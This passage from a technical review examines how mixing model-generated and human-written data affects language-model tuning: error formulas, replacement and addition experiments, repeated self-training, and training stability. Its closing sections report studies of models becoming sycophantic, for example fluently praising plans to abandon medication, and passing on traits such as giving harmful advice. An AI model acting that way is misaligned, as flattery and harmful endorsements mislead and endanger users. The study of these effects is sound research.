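adding to n human examples: p²b² + (1 − p)σ²/n

replacing within a total of N: p²b² + σ²/N

With the same bias and variance as before, and n and N both equal to 100:

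| Generated share | Error when adding | Error when replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0094 | 0.0104 |
| 20% | 0.0096 | 0.0116 |
| 30% | 0.0106 | 0.0136 |
| 50% | 0.0150 | 0.0200 |
| 90% | 0.0334 | 0.0424 |

Replacing human examples with generated ones does harm from the first example, but the harm grows with the square of the generated share, so it is hard to see at 10% and obvious at 50%. Adding generated examples to the human ones is better than using none until the generated share reaches σ²/(nb²), which is 25% here. With 1,000 human examples, this break-even share would be 2.5%. With 25 or fewer, any amount of this generated data would be better than none.

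### How the bias builds up during training

These formulas describe a finished estimate, whereas a language model learns step by step. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, which found an error floor when the two sources are mixed, also splits the error that remains after a given amount of training into four parts. Three of them shrink as training continues on new data. They come from the model's starting point, noise in the answers, and the random alternation between two sources that disagree. The fourth part, a steady drift towards the generator's answers, grows as training continues.

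Suppose each training step, at a constant step size, closes 1% of the remaining gap for a single coefficient. The drift reaches 39% of its full size after 50 steps and 99% after 500. A short run can therefore benefit from the extra data before the bias has grown large. This fits Fadaee and Monz's translation results, in which the model trained with ten generated pairs per human one kept up with the others early in training and fell behind later.

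The drift also depends on model size. A small model cannot represent every difference between the generator's answers and people's, so it copies fewer of them. In the paper's theory, a larger model fits the human data better but also picks up more of the generator's bias.

Training on the generated data first and the human data second removes the floor, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit. For one coefficient, the paper proves that the generated stage helps only if

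b² + σ²/m < (starting error)²

where the starting error is the distance between the untrained coefficient and the correct one. With b = 0.2 and σ² = 1, a model that starts 0.3 away needs more than 20 generated examples to gain anything. A model that starts within 0.2 cannot gain from any number of them. The amount of human data in the second stage doesn't affect whether the generated stage helps, though it does reduce the size of the effect. A developer who already has a good model should thus expect less from a generated first stage than one who starts from a poor model.

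### Replacing human examples

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, raised the generated share from 0% to 50%, apparently with the total size fixed. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They first tuned each model on human data for a task and had it write new examples of its own. They then trained it further on a mixture of human and self-generated examples, without filtering the latter. Most of the runs used the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scored as follows:

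| Task | 0% generated | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Code | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |

Du and colleagues conclude that a generated share of up to 20% is safe and that something changes between 20% and 25%, but their results don't require a threshold, because a smooth curve would look much the same. If the loss in mathematics grew with the square of the share and reached 9.9 points at 50%, it would be 0.4 points at 10%, 1.6 at 20% and 3.6 at 30%. The measured losses were 0.4, 1.3 and 4.8. All five tasks did somewhat worse at 30% than such a curve predicts, so there may be some extra acceleration.

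The paper's exact figures also need caution because some of them conflict. Three of its tables give the mathematics score at a 30% share as 19.3, but a fourth gives 23.8. One of the paper's main claims, that a model's confidence becomes unreliable before its accuracy falls, depends on the 23.8. The paper's formula for the safe share gives about 16% for the largest model, while the text gives 27%. The paper also states that models stay within 3% of their baseline at a 20% share, but this is true only in percentage points. In relative terms, the mathematics score fell by 5% and the code score by 7%.

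The finding that larger models tolerate more generated data also depends on the choice of measure. In mathematics, at a 30% generated share, the smallest model's score fell from 8.2 to 5.1 and the largest model's fell from 28.6 to 24.1. The largest model lost a smaller fraction of its score (16% against 38%) but more points (4.5 against 3.1).

Most of the generated solutions in this experiment were probably wrong, because the 6.9-billion-parameter model that wrote them could solve only about a quarter of the mathematics problems and nobody checked its solutions. The experiment is a fair test of unfiltered self-generated data from a weak model, but its results don't reliably predict how distilled data would perform.

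Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, also kept the total fixed. They tuned models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on two tasks: answering questions about long stories (22,040 examples) and completing short ones (20,000 examples). In both tasks and at all three sizes, the loss on human-written test examples rose with the generated share, and it had already risen at 10%.

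Ashok and May, by contrast, replaced up to 90% of their human examples with little drop in performance. This may be partly because they scored labels and answers, whereas test loss depends on the probability a model gives to the exact words a person wrote. A model's wording can become less like human wording for some time before the model starts giving wrong answers.

### Adding to a fixed human set

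Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small set of human-written examples (2,204 for the questions and 2,000 for the stories) and added more and more generated ones. This time the two tasks gave opposite results. On the questions, the models improved as generated data was added, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse once the generated share reached about 80%. On the stories, performance declined as the share rose.

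The generated questions were much closer to the human ones than the generated stories were. Zhu and colleagues measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.006 to 0.011 for the questions and 2.5 to 3.0 for the stories. The prompts may have caused part of the gap, because they called for engaging stories on topics such as betrayal, horror and revenge, while the human stories are mostly about everyday events. With about 2,000 human examples in both tasks, a larger bias means a lower break-even share, as in the formula for adding.

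The generated stories were more varied than the human ones, measured by the proportion of unique five-word sequences, yet models trained only on them did worse than models trained only on human stories. On the questions, moderately varied additions helped more than highly varied ones, particularly for the 1-billion-parameter model.

An older experiment gives a similar picture for general instruction tuning. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, built a set of about 40,000 Chinese examples that human annotators had checked and revised. They then added 0, 2,560 or 41,000 pairs with answers written by GPT-4, which made the generated share 0%, 6% or 51%. After ten passes over the data, a model with 7 billion parameters scored:

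| Test | No generated pairs | 2,560 | 41,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, no worked examples in the prompt | 37.6 | 39.2 | 34.4 |
| AGIEval, five worked examples | 33.6 | 34.1 | 31.7 |
| CMMLU, no worked examples | 37.3 | 37.7 | 36.2 |
| CMMLU, five worked examples | 37.2 | 36.9 | 35.1 |

Song and colleagues also tested the models after five and fifteen passes. The larger addition of generated data gave the lowest score in all twelve comparisons, and the smaller addition beat human data alone in eight. Because they tested only two additions, the turning point could be almost anywhere up to 51%.

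The human data in this experiment had an advantage on these tests. AGIEval and CMMLU consist of exam-style multiple-choice questions, and much of the human set came from exams and other questions with a single correct answer. The generated pairs came from a general pool of instructions. Adding 41,000 of them moved the training data away from the tests' format, which might have lowered the scores even if people had written every pair. The human set also contained model-written text, since ChatGPT had translated its mathematics examples, more than a quarter of the total, before the annotators reviewed them.

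The result was nearly the opposite for Lucie-7B, an open French–English model, with a much larger generated share. Its developers released two tuned versions. One was tuned on 214,512 examples that people had written or that came from older datasets fitted into templates. About a fifth of these were machine translations of human-written pairs. The other was tuned on 105,916 such examples and 1,278,504 generated ones, a generated share of 92%.

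The model tuned on the mostly generated mixture scored nearly 20 points higher on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, than both the untuned model and the version tuned on human data. The two tuned versions did about equally well in other languages, including French, even though only about 6% of the mostly generated set was French. The version tuned on the mostly generated set did clearly worse only on long inputs. It could find a sentence hidden in up to about 22,000 tokens of text, compared with 32,000 for the version tuned on human data. The developers suspect that longer training on short examples caused this.

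This comparison does not isolate the generated share, because the second set was also more than six times as large, contained half as many human examples, and included about 200,000 generated mathematics problems. The same number of human-written mathematics problems might have raised the score as much or more. Still, a 92% generated share does not necessarily damage a model in one round.

### When a model writes every answer

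*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using human questions without human answers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote every answer, and the much weaker Llama 2 7B was trained on these answers. The 70B model either wrote several answers to each human question, reworded the questions before answering them, or wrote and answered new questions modelled on the human ones.

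Chan and colleagues tested each strategy on school mathematics, database queries and science questions. They started from 100, 1,000 or several thousand human questions and built training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs. With 100 human questions, accuracy changed as follows:

| Task and strategy | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, new answers | 25.9% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
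| Mathematics, new questions | 26.8% | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| Database queries, new answers | 38.5% | 49.3% | 40.7% |
| Database queries, new questions | 38.1% | 65.7% | 71.2% |

Training on too many answers to the same 100 database questions made the model worse, while adding new questions kept improving it. The same teacher model wrote all the answers in both cases, so the generated share was 100% throughout, and the decline must have come from repeating the questions. Researchers who keep adding generated pairs based on a few seeds could easily mistake this effect for harm from a higher generated share.

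Writing a new question takes an extra model call, so Chan and colleagues count a new question as two calls and a new answer as one. For the same total number of calls, new answers worked best when there were few calls per human question. New or reworded questions became the better choice at 27 to 51 calls per human question with 100 human questions, at about 18 on average with 1,000, and at about 16 with the largest sets. If that pattern held for 3,200 seed instructions, new answers would be the better choice up to roughly 50,000 calls.

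The choice of strategy mattered much less with many human questions. With 7,500 mathematics questions to start from, training on 100,000 pairs brought the model to between 65.8% and 68.2% accuracy under all three strategies. When Llama 2 7B wrote the new questions instead of a stronger model, accuracy on mathematics fell by about 15%, although the 70B model still supplied the answers. But rewording questions worked about as well with the weaker model as with the stronger one.

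Removing wrong answers from the database data brought no significant improvement. The teacher got only about 10% of the questions wrong, far below the 50% at which Feng and colleagues' theorem predicts trouble. Chan and colleagues suggest two further reasons: a weak student may learn something even from a strong teacher's mistakes, and filtering leaves fewer distinct questions. Selection helped far more in instruction backtranslation, where many of the unfiltered pairs were poor.

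### A contrast from pretraining

The best-known figure for a good generated share, about 30%, comes from pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed unfiltered web text with text from a 7-billion-parameter model, which either rephrased web pages or wrote new textbook-style passages.

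At large data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook-style passages were more sensitive to the share. A mixture with 33% textbook-style text beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but one with 67% did worse.

The mixtures had the same number of tokens, so generated text replaced human text here but still helped. The replacement formula allows this if the generated examples are less noisy than the human ones. Raw web pages contain a lot of clutter that rephrasing can remove, but seed pairs contain less because people write them specifically as good examples, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to instruction tuning.

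Kang and colleagues' results on model size agree more with the theory of stochastic gradient descent than with Du and colleagues. A 67% share of rephrased text was slightly better than a 33% share at large data budgets but slightly worse for large models. The advantage of a 33% share of textbook-style text over web text appeared to shrink as models grew.

### Why the results disagree

The strength of the teacher explains one of the largest disagreements. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model fell from 24.1% to 14.2% when half of its training data were generated, while Chan and colleagues' student rose from 15.0% to 68.2% when a model wrote all of its training answers. The two experiments used different base models and amounts of data, but Du and colleagues' generator also solved only about 24% of the test problems, compared with 94.6% for Chan and colleagues' generator.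 Du and colleagues' generator was also the model being trained, so its unfiltered output could add no knowledge that the model lacked.

The best human weight also depends on the test, because the bias b measures the distance between the generated data and what the test rewards. Human data can also be some distance from what the test rewards. In the earlier example, the averages of the 100 human examples and 1,000 generated ones are 0.2 apart. For the same data, the best human weight is 0.80 if the test rewards answers at the human average, but 0.02 if it rewards answers at the generated average, as a judge that prefers a model's style might. Song and colleagues' exam questions favoured their human set, and loss on human text favoured Zhu and colleagues' human examples. Lucie's mathematics score probably favoured the generated set, which included 200,000 mathematics problems.

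These studies found harm at different shares of generated data. When generated examples replaced human ones, Zhu and colleagues saw harm at 10%, Du and colleagues found statistically significant harm at 30%, and Ashok and May saw little until 90%. When generated examples were added to human ones, the effect turned negative somewhere below 51% for Song and colleagues. For one of Zhu and colleagues' models, it turned negative at about 80% on questions and much earlier on stories. Kang and colleagues found the greatest benefit near 30%, about the same share at which Du and colleagues found clear harm.

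The break-even share σ²/(nb²) depends on the number of human examples and the square of the generator's bias. Both varied greatly between these experiments, which is one reason not to expect a common threshold. Halving the bias would quadruple the break-even share, while collecting ten times as many human pairs would cut it to a tenth. The second prediction is more surprising, but these experiments did not test it on language models, because none of them added generated pairs to human sets of several different sizes.

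## What happens when a model is tuned on its own pairs repeatedly

The bias in self-generated pairs can grow or shrink from round to round as the model that writes them changes. Luo and colleagues ran the closest test of this in instruction tuning, keeping all their human data and adding more self-generated instructions every round.

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tuned five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for four reasoning tests: GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro. Training began with human-written examples for each test. In every round, the current model wrote new questions, GPT-5 mini checked the answers and corrected any that were wrong, and 500 of the resulting pairs were added to the training set. Each round restarted from the original model to separate damage done by the data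 from drift in the model's weights.

After five rounds, the average scores on the four tests were:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mean of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.45% | 55.53% |
| Human data only | 44.55% | 56.62% |
| Human data plus few-shot synthesis | 43.66% | 55.86% |
| Human data plus Self-Instruct | 43.90% | 55.93% |
| Human data plus KITE | 45.23% | 57.45% |

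In few-shot synthesis, the model imitates a handful of seed examples. KITE is Luo and colleagues' own method.

With ordinary self-generated pairs (Self-Instruct), models scored lower than with human data alone in all 20 combinations of model and test, and each model kept less than half of its average gain from human data. But no model's average fell below its starting point. Luo and colleagues say that keeping the human data rules out a catastrophic fall by construction, as the theory of accumulation would suggest.

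The generated share may also have stayed low. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, and if the researchers used all of them, the 2,500 generated pairs made up about a quarter of the final set.

The differences are small, and the scores may come from single runs, although Luo and colleagues report them as means of three. All 70 scores on MATH and GPQA correspond to a whole number of correct answers, but a mean of three differing runs would do so only about a third of the time. The direction of the difference is consistent across models, but its size is uncertain.

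### Strong skills improve and weak ones decline

Luo and colleagues suspected that the averages hid larger changes in particular skills. To estimate those changes, they used DINA, a model from educational testing. A language model first tags each problem with the skills it requires. DINA assumes that a solver who has mastered all of those skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and that any other solver does so 10% of the time. It then uses the solver's right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the solver has mastered each skill.

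Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated data from few-shot synthesis left its overall GSM8K score almost unchanged (78.3% before and 78.0% after five rounds). However, some skills that were already good, such as handling data and money, improved, while algebra and scheduling, which were weak, got worse. The researchers call this a "polarization of competence" and found similar patterns on the other tests.

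One explanation is that a model writing its own questions without outside guidance produces too many of the kind it already handles well. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the same tendency and counters it by showing the question-writing model up to five examples from a small pool of outside data.

DINA probably exaggerates the changes, though. If a problem needs only one skill and the odds of mastery start out even, the odds after testing are 9 raised to the power of (right answers − wrong answers). With 100 such problems, 51 right answers give a 99% probability of mastery and 49 give 1%, so two more mistakes could make a skill appear lost. Luo and colleagues treat the estimates as a rough guide for choosing what to generate, which seems right.

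### How KITE chooses new questions

KITE's first stage prompts the model to write questions about its weak skills, those with an estimated mastery below 30%. To make the questions less predictable, it multiplies each next token's probability by the token's rank to the power of 0.75, then rescales. This increases the ratio of the tenth most likely token's probability to the top token's by a factor of 5.6.

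The second stage picks 500 of the resulting 2,000 questions. The model answers each question ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving less weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. It discards the 20% of questions with the least disagreement and the 20% with the most. If all ten answers agree, the model is either consistently right or consistently wrong, and if they vary widely, the question is probably too hard.

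Most of KITE's gain appears to come from targeting weak skills. Without that targeting, KITE brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 43.2%, below both the starting model and Self-Instruct. Removing the rank adjustment lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The second stage also contributes, since a similar method that targets weaknesses but skips that stage reached 44.57%, about the same as human data alone.

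Luo and colleagues continued KITE for nine rounds with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The model's scores rose on every test in every round, but by less each time. They didn't run the other methods for nine rounds, so Self-Instruct might have stayed level or begun to decline.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) also found that the effect of repeated training depends on what a model is asked to write. A model that repeatedly trained on its own rewrites of passages got worse, and its rewrites became shorter, while a model that trained on the implications it wrote out from the passages remained stable.

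The greatest limitation of Luo and colleagues' experiment is its outside checker. GPT-5 mini corrected the answers, so one model's mistakes could not easily become the next model's training data. Luo and colleagues reply that every method used the same checker, so distillation cannot explain why KITE beat the others. That is fair, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen without the checker.

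In their one test outside reasoning, which is only suggestive, they turned Wikipedia text into an instruction dataset and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct recursively on its own output. When they sampled text at a high temperature, perplexity on real articles rose in every round from the first to the fifth. When they used KITE without its skill targeting, perplexity stayed level.

### Filtering on reasoning as well as answers

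Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, removed the outside model altogether. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, trained on some of them, and repeated this for five rounds, each time continuing from the previous round's weights. People had written the problems and the answer key, but the model wrote every solution it trained on. The scores on new problems, starting from 80.5%, were:

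| Solutions kept | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those with the most common answer | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the correct answer | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the correct answer and sound reasoning | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The reasoning filter recalculates the arithmetic with ordinary software and requires at least 80% of the steps it can read to be right. It also checks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. In the first round, it rejected 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang calls these solutions lucky guesses and argues that training on them teaches the model the faulty steps.

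Without a filter, the model got steadily worse after the first round, even though about 78% of its initial solutions had the right answer. Amin and colleagues saw a similar decline when Gemma 2 2B trained on all its own answers. Choosing the most common answer, which requires no answer key, prevented the decline almost as well as checking against the key. Some of the difference may be due to the size of the training sets, since the unfiltered set had 7,473 solutions in the first round and the set with correct answers had 46,836.

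Zhang cut off test answers at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that reasons at length. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen3 model of the same size, tuned to answer without a long reasoning stage, started at 93.6% on GSM8K. Part of the large gain from the reasoning filter may therefore come from learning to finish answers within the limit. But the filtered model also improved on MATH problems, from 45.5% to 51.2%, while the unfiltered one fell to 41.4%. Zhang tested only one model and does not report how much results varied between training seeds.

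### Seed examples plus correct solutions

In *Better, Faster* (2026), Zhong, Ding and colleagues kept a fixed seed set in training, as a developer with a few human-written pairs might. The seed set contained 1,000 worked solutions, though DeepSeek-R1 had written the reasoning. In each round, a model attempted a larger set of questions, and the researchers retrained the base model on the seed set plus the latest correct solutions. They compared their own method, HSIR, with two existing ones, STaR and ReST-EM.

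The averages below cover three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Training on the seed set alone gave 62.5%.

| Method | Self-generated share in round 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, one attempt per question | about 84% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM, ten attempts | about 98% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR | about 97% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 71.3% |

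The method with the smallest share of self-generated data did worst. Sampling ten times produces correct solutions to harder questions, and that variety seems to matter more than the seed set's smaller weight. All three methods kept only correct answers, so these results provide little evidence about unfiltered data. HSIR outperformed even training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all the questions, which gave 70.5%.

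Selecting correct solutions fills the training set with easy material, because easy questions produce many more correct solutions than hard ones. Luo and colleagues describe much the same effect. Even the largest model found no correct solution in ten attempts for more than 500 of the roughly 8,000 medical questions. HSIR recovers some failed attempts by finding a step where the model had already reached the right answer, cutting the solution off there and asking for a final answer. It also discards repetitive reasoning.

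A model can get worse at one task while its score on another holds steady. Zhong and colleagues also trained models to prefer their own correct solutions to their incorrect ones, continuing from the previous weights each round. With an existing method of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K stayed near 92% on that test from the first round to the third, but its score on the medical questions fell from 52.6% to 41.3%. With HSIR's selection, the medical score stayed at about 53.5%, so repeated self-training did not have to cause the loss.

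### Generated answers as hints

In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) used generated answers as hints rather than training a model to reproduce them. Gemma 4 is given only the name of a topic and writes a question, some reasoning and an answer. One copy of the model, the student, then answers the question without the generated reasoning or answer. Another copy, the teacher, is given both and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the student's response. The student learns to match those probabilities. If the hint contains an implausible step, the teacher can give it a low probability.

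To test this, Sick and colleagues switched off their quality filters and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones. The smaller Gemma model started at 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Wrong answers added | Trained on the answer | Answer used as a hint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

With the filters on, the hint method scored 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. This is the longest of these experiments and it used no human-written pairs, but the score levelled off without collapsing.

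The model achieved these results when answering without first reasoning at length. When allowed to reason, it started at 69.9% and gained only 1.2 points, so much of the larger gain without reasoning may come from recovering knowledge the model already had. Training on some topics also lowered its score on MATH problems.

Other work on this kind of training, known as on-policy self-distillation, is less encouraging. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found only modest gains in a narrow range of settings, even though the teacher had reference solutions. Longer training generally lowered accuracy. In one comparison, removing the solutions hardly changed the result, which suggests that the student had mainly picked up the teacher's longer style of reasoning. Hints mattered more for Sick and colleagues, whose gain on MMLU shrank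 from 10.2 points to 3.1 without them.

### Loss spikes, gradients and differences between seeds

The multi-round experiments by Luo's, Zhang's, Zhong's and Sick's teams support "destabilises" in the sense that scores stall or fall between rounds. They are not evidence that the optimiser fails, because none of them measures how loss spikes or gradient norms change as the self-generated share rises.

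To measure optimiser failure, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) trained models on corpora with added noise, using 20 random seeds for each setting. It counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats (a unit of log probability) per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. A similar test for instruction tuning would vary only the share of self-generated data. Even 20 seeds would give only a rough estimate, since the true failure rate for a setting could be as high as about 14% even if none of its runs diverged.

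Luo and colleagues report the spread between seeds. Averaged over all models and tests, the standard deviation was 0.43 points with human data alone and 0.49 with Self-Instruct. But the untrained models, which have no training seed to vary, had a standard deviation of 0.41, so most of the spread must come from the testing. The remaining difference is tiny.

In pretraining, generated data can reduce the variation in results between random seeds. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared web text with an equal mixture of web and generated text over 72 runs, and the mixture's results varied up to 2.5 times less. In contrast, *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* found more failed runs with generated data, but those runs involved small classifiers trained on a few hundred examples.

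There is also a mathematical reason to expect smooth training on self-generated text. Suppose a model with output probabilities p(y) trains on unfiltered samples from itself at a temperature of 1, starting from the weights that produced them. Its average first update is

Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Only sampling noise moves the model. A lower temperature gives the updates a direction, towards outputs that are already common. Zhang sampled at 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens, and without a filter the model's solutions became much more alike over five rounds. The loss curve could look healthy throughout such a decline.

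*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found a large loss spike at the start of fine-tuning, and suggests that mixing in pre-training data reduces the spike by making the change in data smaller. Training on a model's own output should change the data even less. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a model's own reasoning had lower perplexity than GPT-4o's and interfered less with what the model already knew.

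Some training objectives become unreliable as generated answers improve. SPIN, a self-play method, trains a model to raise the probability of a human answer relative to its own earlier answer to the same question. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACE* that if the two answers are identical, the difference is zero whatever the model's weights, so the loss has no gradient. SPIN's average score peaked in the second round and then fell. A loss with no gradient would leave the model unchanged, so the fall probably comes from small remaining differences between the answers that have little to do with quality. Wang and colleagues score the human and generated answers separately, which keeps the loss informative, and their models improved more steadily than SPIN's.

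The closest thing to optimiser failure comes from self-distillation, where the teacher's targets can change as the student learns. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) found that sudden drops in response length coincided with unstable gradients. Updating the teacher more slowly helps. In experiments by Sick and colleagues, the MMLU score was 38.1% when the teacher copied the student after every step and 47.7% when it averaged the student's weights over about 20 steps. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) reports stable training when the teacher stays frozen between occasional updates.

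Only *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the weight on a model's own signal and tracks what happens during training. It adds self-distillation to reinforcement learning to teach a style. At high weights, the model picked up the style quickly, but then its next-token probabilities suddenly spread out and it failed at both the style and the task. At lower weights, the model avoided this but learned the style more slowly. The weighted signal comes from a teacher that changes during training because it shares the student's parameters, whereas the pairs in a round of instruction tuning stay fixed.

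## How the mix changes a model's behaviour and preferences

Generated pairs can pass on habits as well as skills. If the model that wrote them tends to flatter people, a model trained on them may too, and repeated rounds could turn a mild habit into a strong one. Roe and colleagues tested this with seven traits: sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", and giving harmful advice.

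### Traits mostly persist or fade

Roe and colleagues gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models a trait by tuning them on a small set of model-written examples, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. They used three training methods. In supervised tuning, models learned from their predecessors' answers to requests for everyday advice. In synthetic-document training, they learned from free-form documents, as a base model does from web pages written by other models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of the predecessor's answer relative to the initial model's answer to the same question.

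GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait. The 15-point definition of amplification requires only one high score from the fourth round onwards, so it includes brief spikes as well as lasting growth.

Traits mostly persisted or faded under supervised tuning. Bliss stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 generated answers per round, and in one experiment it lasted at least 20 rounds without growing. Traits grew only when the datasets were tiny. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 seed examples and each later one on 30 or 40 generated answers, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round.

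The researchers repeated the amplifying experiments with new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same first tuned model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained that model as well. The second result probably makes amplification look rarer than it is, because with so few examples the retrained model often failed to acquire the trait at all.

In synthetic-document training, 12 of 270 trials (about 4%) showed amplification. Some of these cases recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so they were not all due to chance.

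### Preference training can add to a trait every round

When each round of DPO continued from the previous model's weights, optimism and bliss grew reliably across a wide range of settings. Misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. When each round restarted from the initial model, traits grew in only one configuration, which used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and the growth stopped after the second round.

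Supervised tuning teaches a model to match its predecessor, so a perfect copy has exactly as much of the trait. DPO teaches it to differ from the initial model. Let e be the predecessor's excess of the trait, meaning its log-odds of showing the trait minus the initial model's. If the two models' answers differ only in this trait, the DPO loss is lowest when the new model's excess is

e/β after restarting from the initial model

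e + e/β after continuing from the predecessor

β controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, and Roe and colleagues tried values from 0.025 to 0.4. At β = 0.1, the two results are 10e and 11e, so both versions would amplify the trait enormously if training reached the minimum. But most runs made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs, so they presumably stopped far short of the minimum and each round changed the model only slightly. Continuing from the old weights accumulated these changes, while restarting discarded them. A restart may therefore offer less protection when each round trains for longer.

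Continuing from the old weights is not enough on its own to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents this way and found no significant amplification.

### Amplified traits often make answers incoherent

In supervised and synthetic-document training, models that amplified a trait usually became less coherent. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by producing little except lucky emojis. Models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies or single tokens. Roe and colleagues see this incoherence as a natural deterrent, because nobody would want to deploy or copy such a model.

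The deterrent is weaker under DPO, where GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the amplified models as coherent, although their sentences had become very short by the fourth round.

It also fails for sycophancy, even under supervised tuning. Models with amplified sycophancy stayed fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. Their praise followed a repetitive template, but someone reading a single answer might not notice. This is the most worrying result in the study, because users may also reward flattery when developers collect their preferences.

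### Flattery appears before preference training

A developer might conclude that supervised tuning is safe and only preference training needs watching. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give a reason to doubt this. They measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Averaged over the three, the rates were:

| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised tuning | After preference training |
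|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

Preference training raised the rate in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 points. This is compatible with Roe and colleagues' result, because they repeated the preference stage and favoured the trait every time, whereas a standard pipeline has one such stage.

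Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the flattery in the training data. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers, using 450 pairs, then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised tuning.

Many of the supervised datasets came from models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may still be the original cause. One dataset of human preferences scored lower than both the supervised and the preference data, which is weak evidence that human data could dilute flattery. The measure may partly reflect tone, though, because the high-scoring datasets contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased". Adding the direction to OLMo 3's activations also barely increased its sycophancy.

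Instruction tuning can make a model more sycophantic even without model-generated data. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning made PaLM-8B, an old Google model, follow users' opinions 26% more often on average. Its instruction data came largely from existing datasets for language tasks, not from a chat model. Wei and colleagues suggest that models never learn from such data to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

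### Why diluting a trait may not work

Human pairs might dilute a trait that generated pairs carry. Roe and colleagues did not test this, because they used model-written seed examples and added no human data later. As a simple estimate, if each new model shows the trait as often as its training data do, and human pairs without the trait make up a share h of every round, then the trait's frequency is multiplied by 1 − h each round. After ten rounds, 48% of the original frequency would remain at the 7.1% human share from the backtranslation numbers, and 0.1% would remain at a 50% share.

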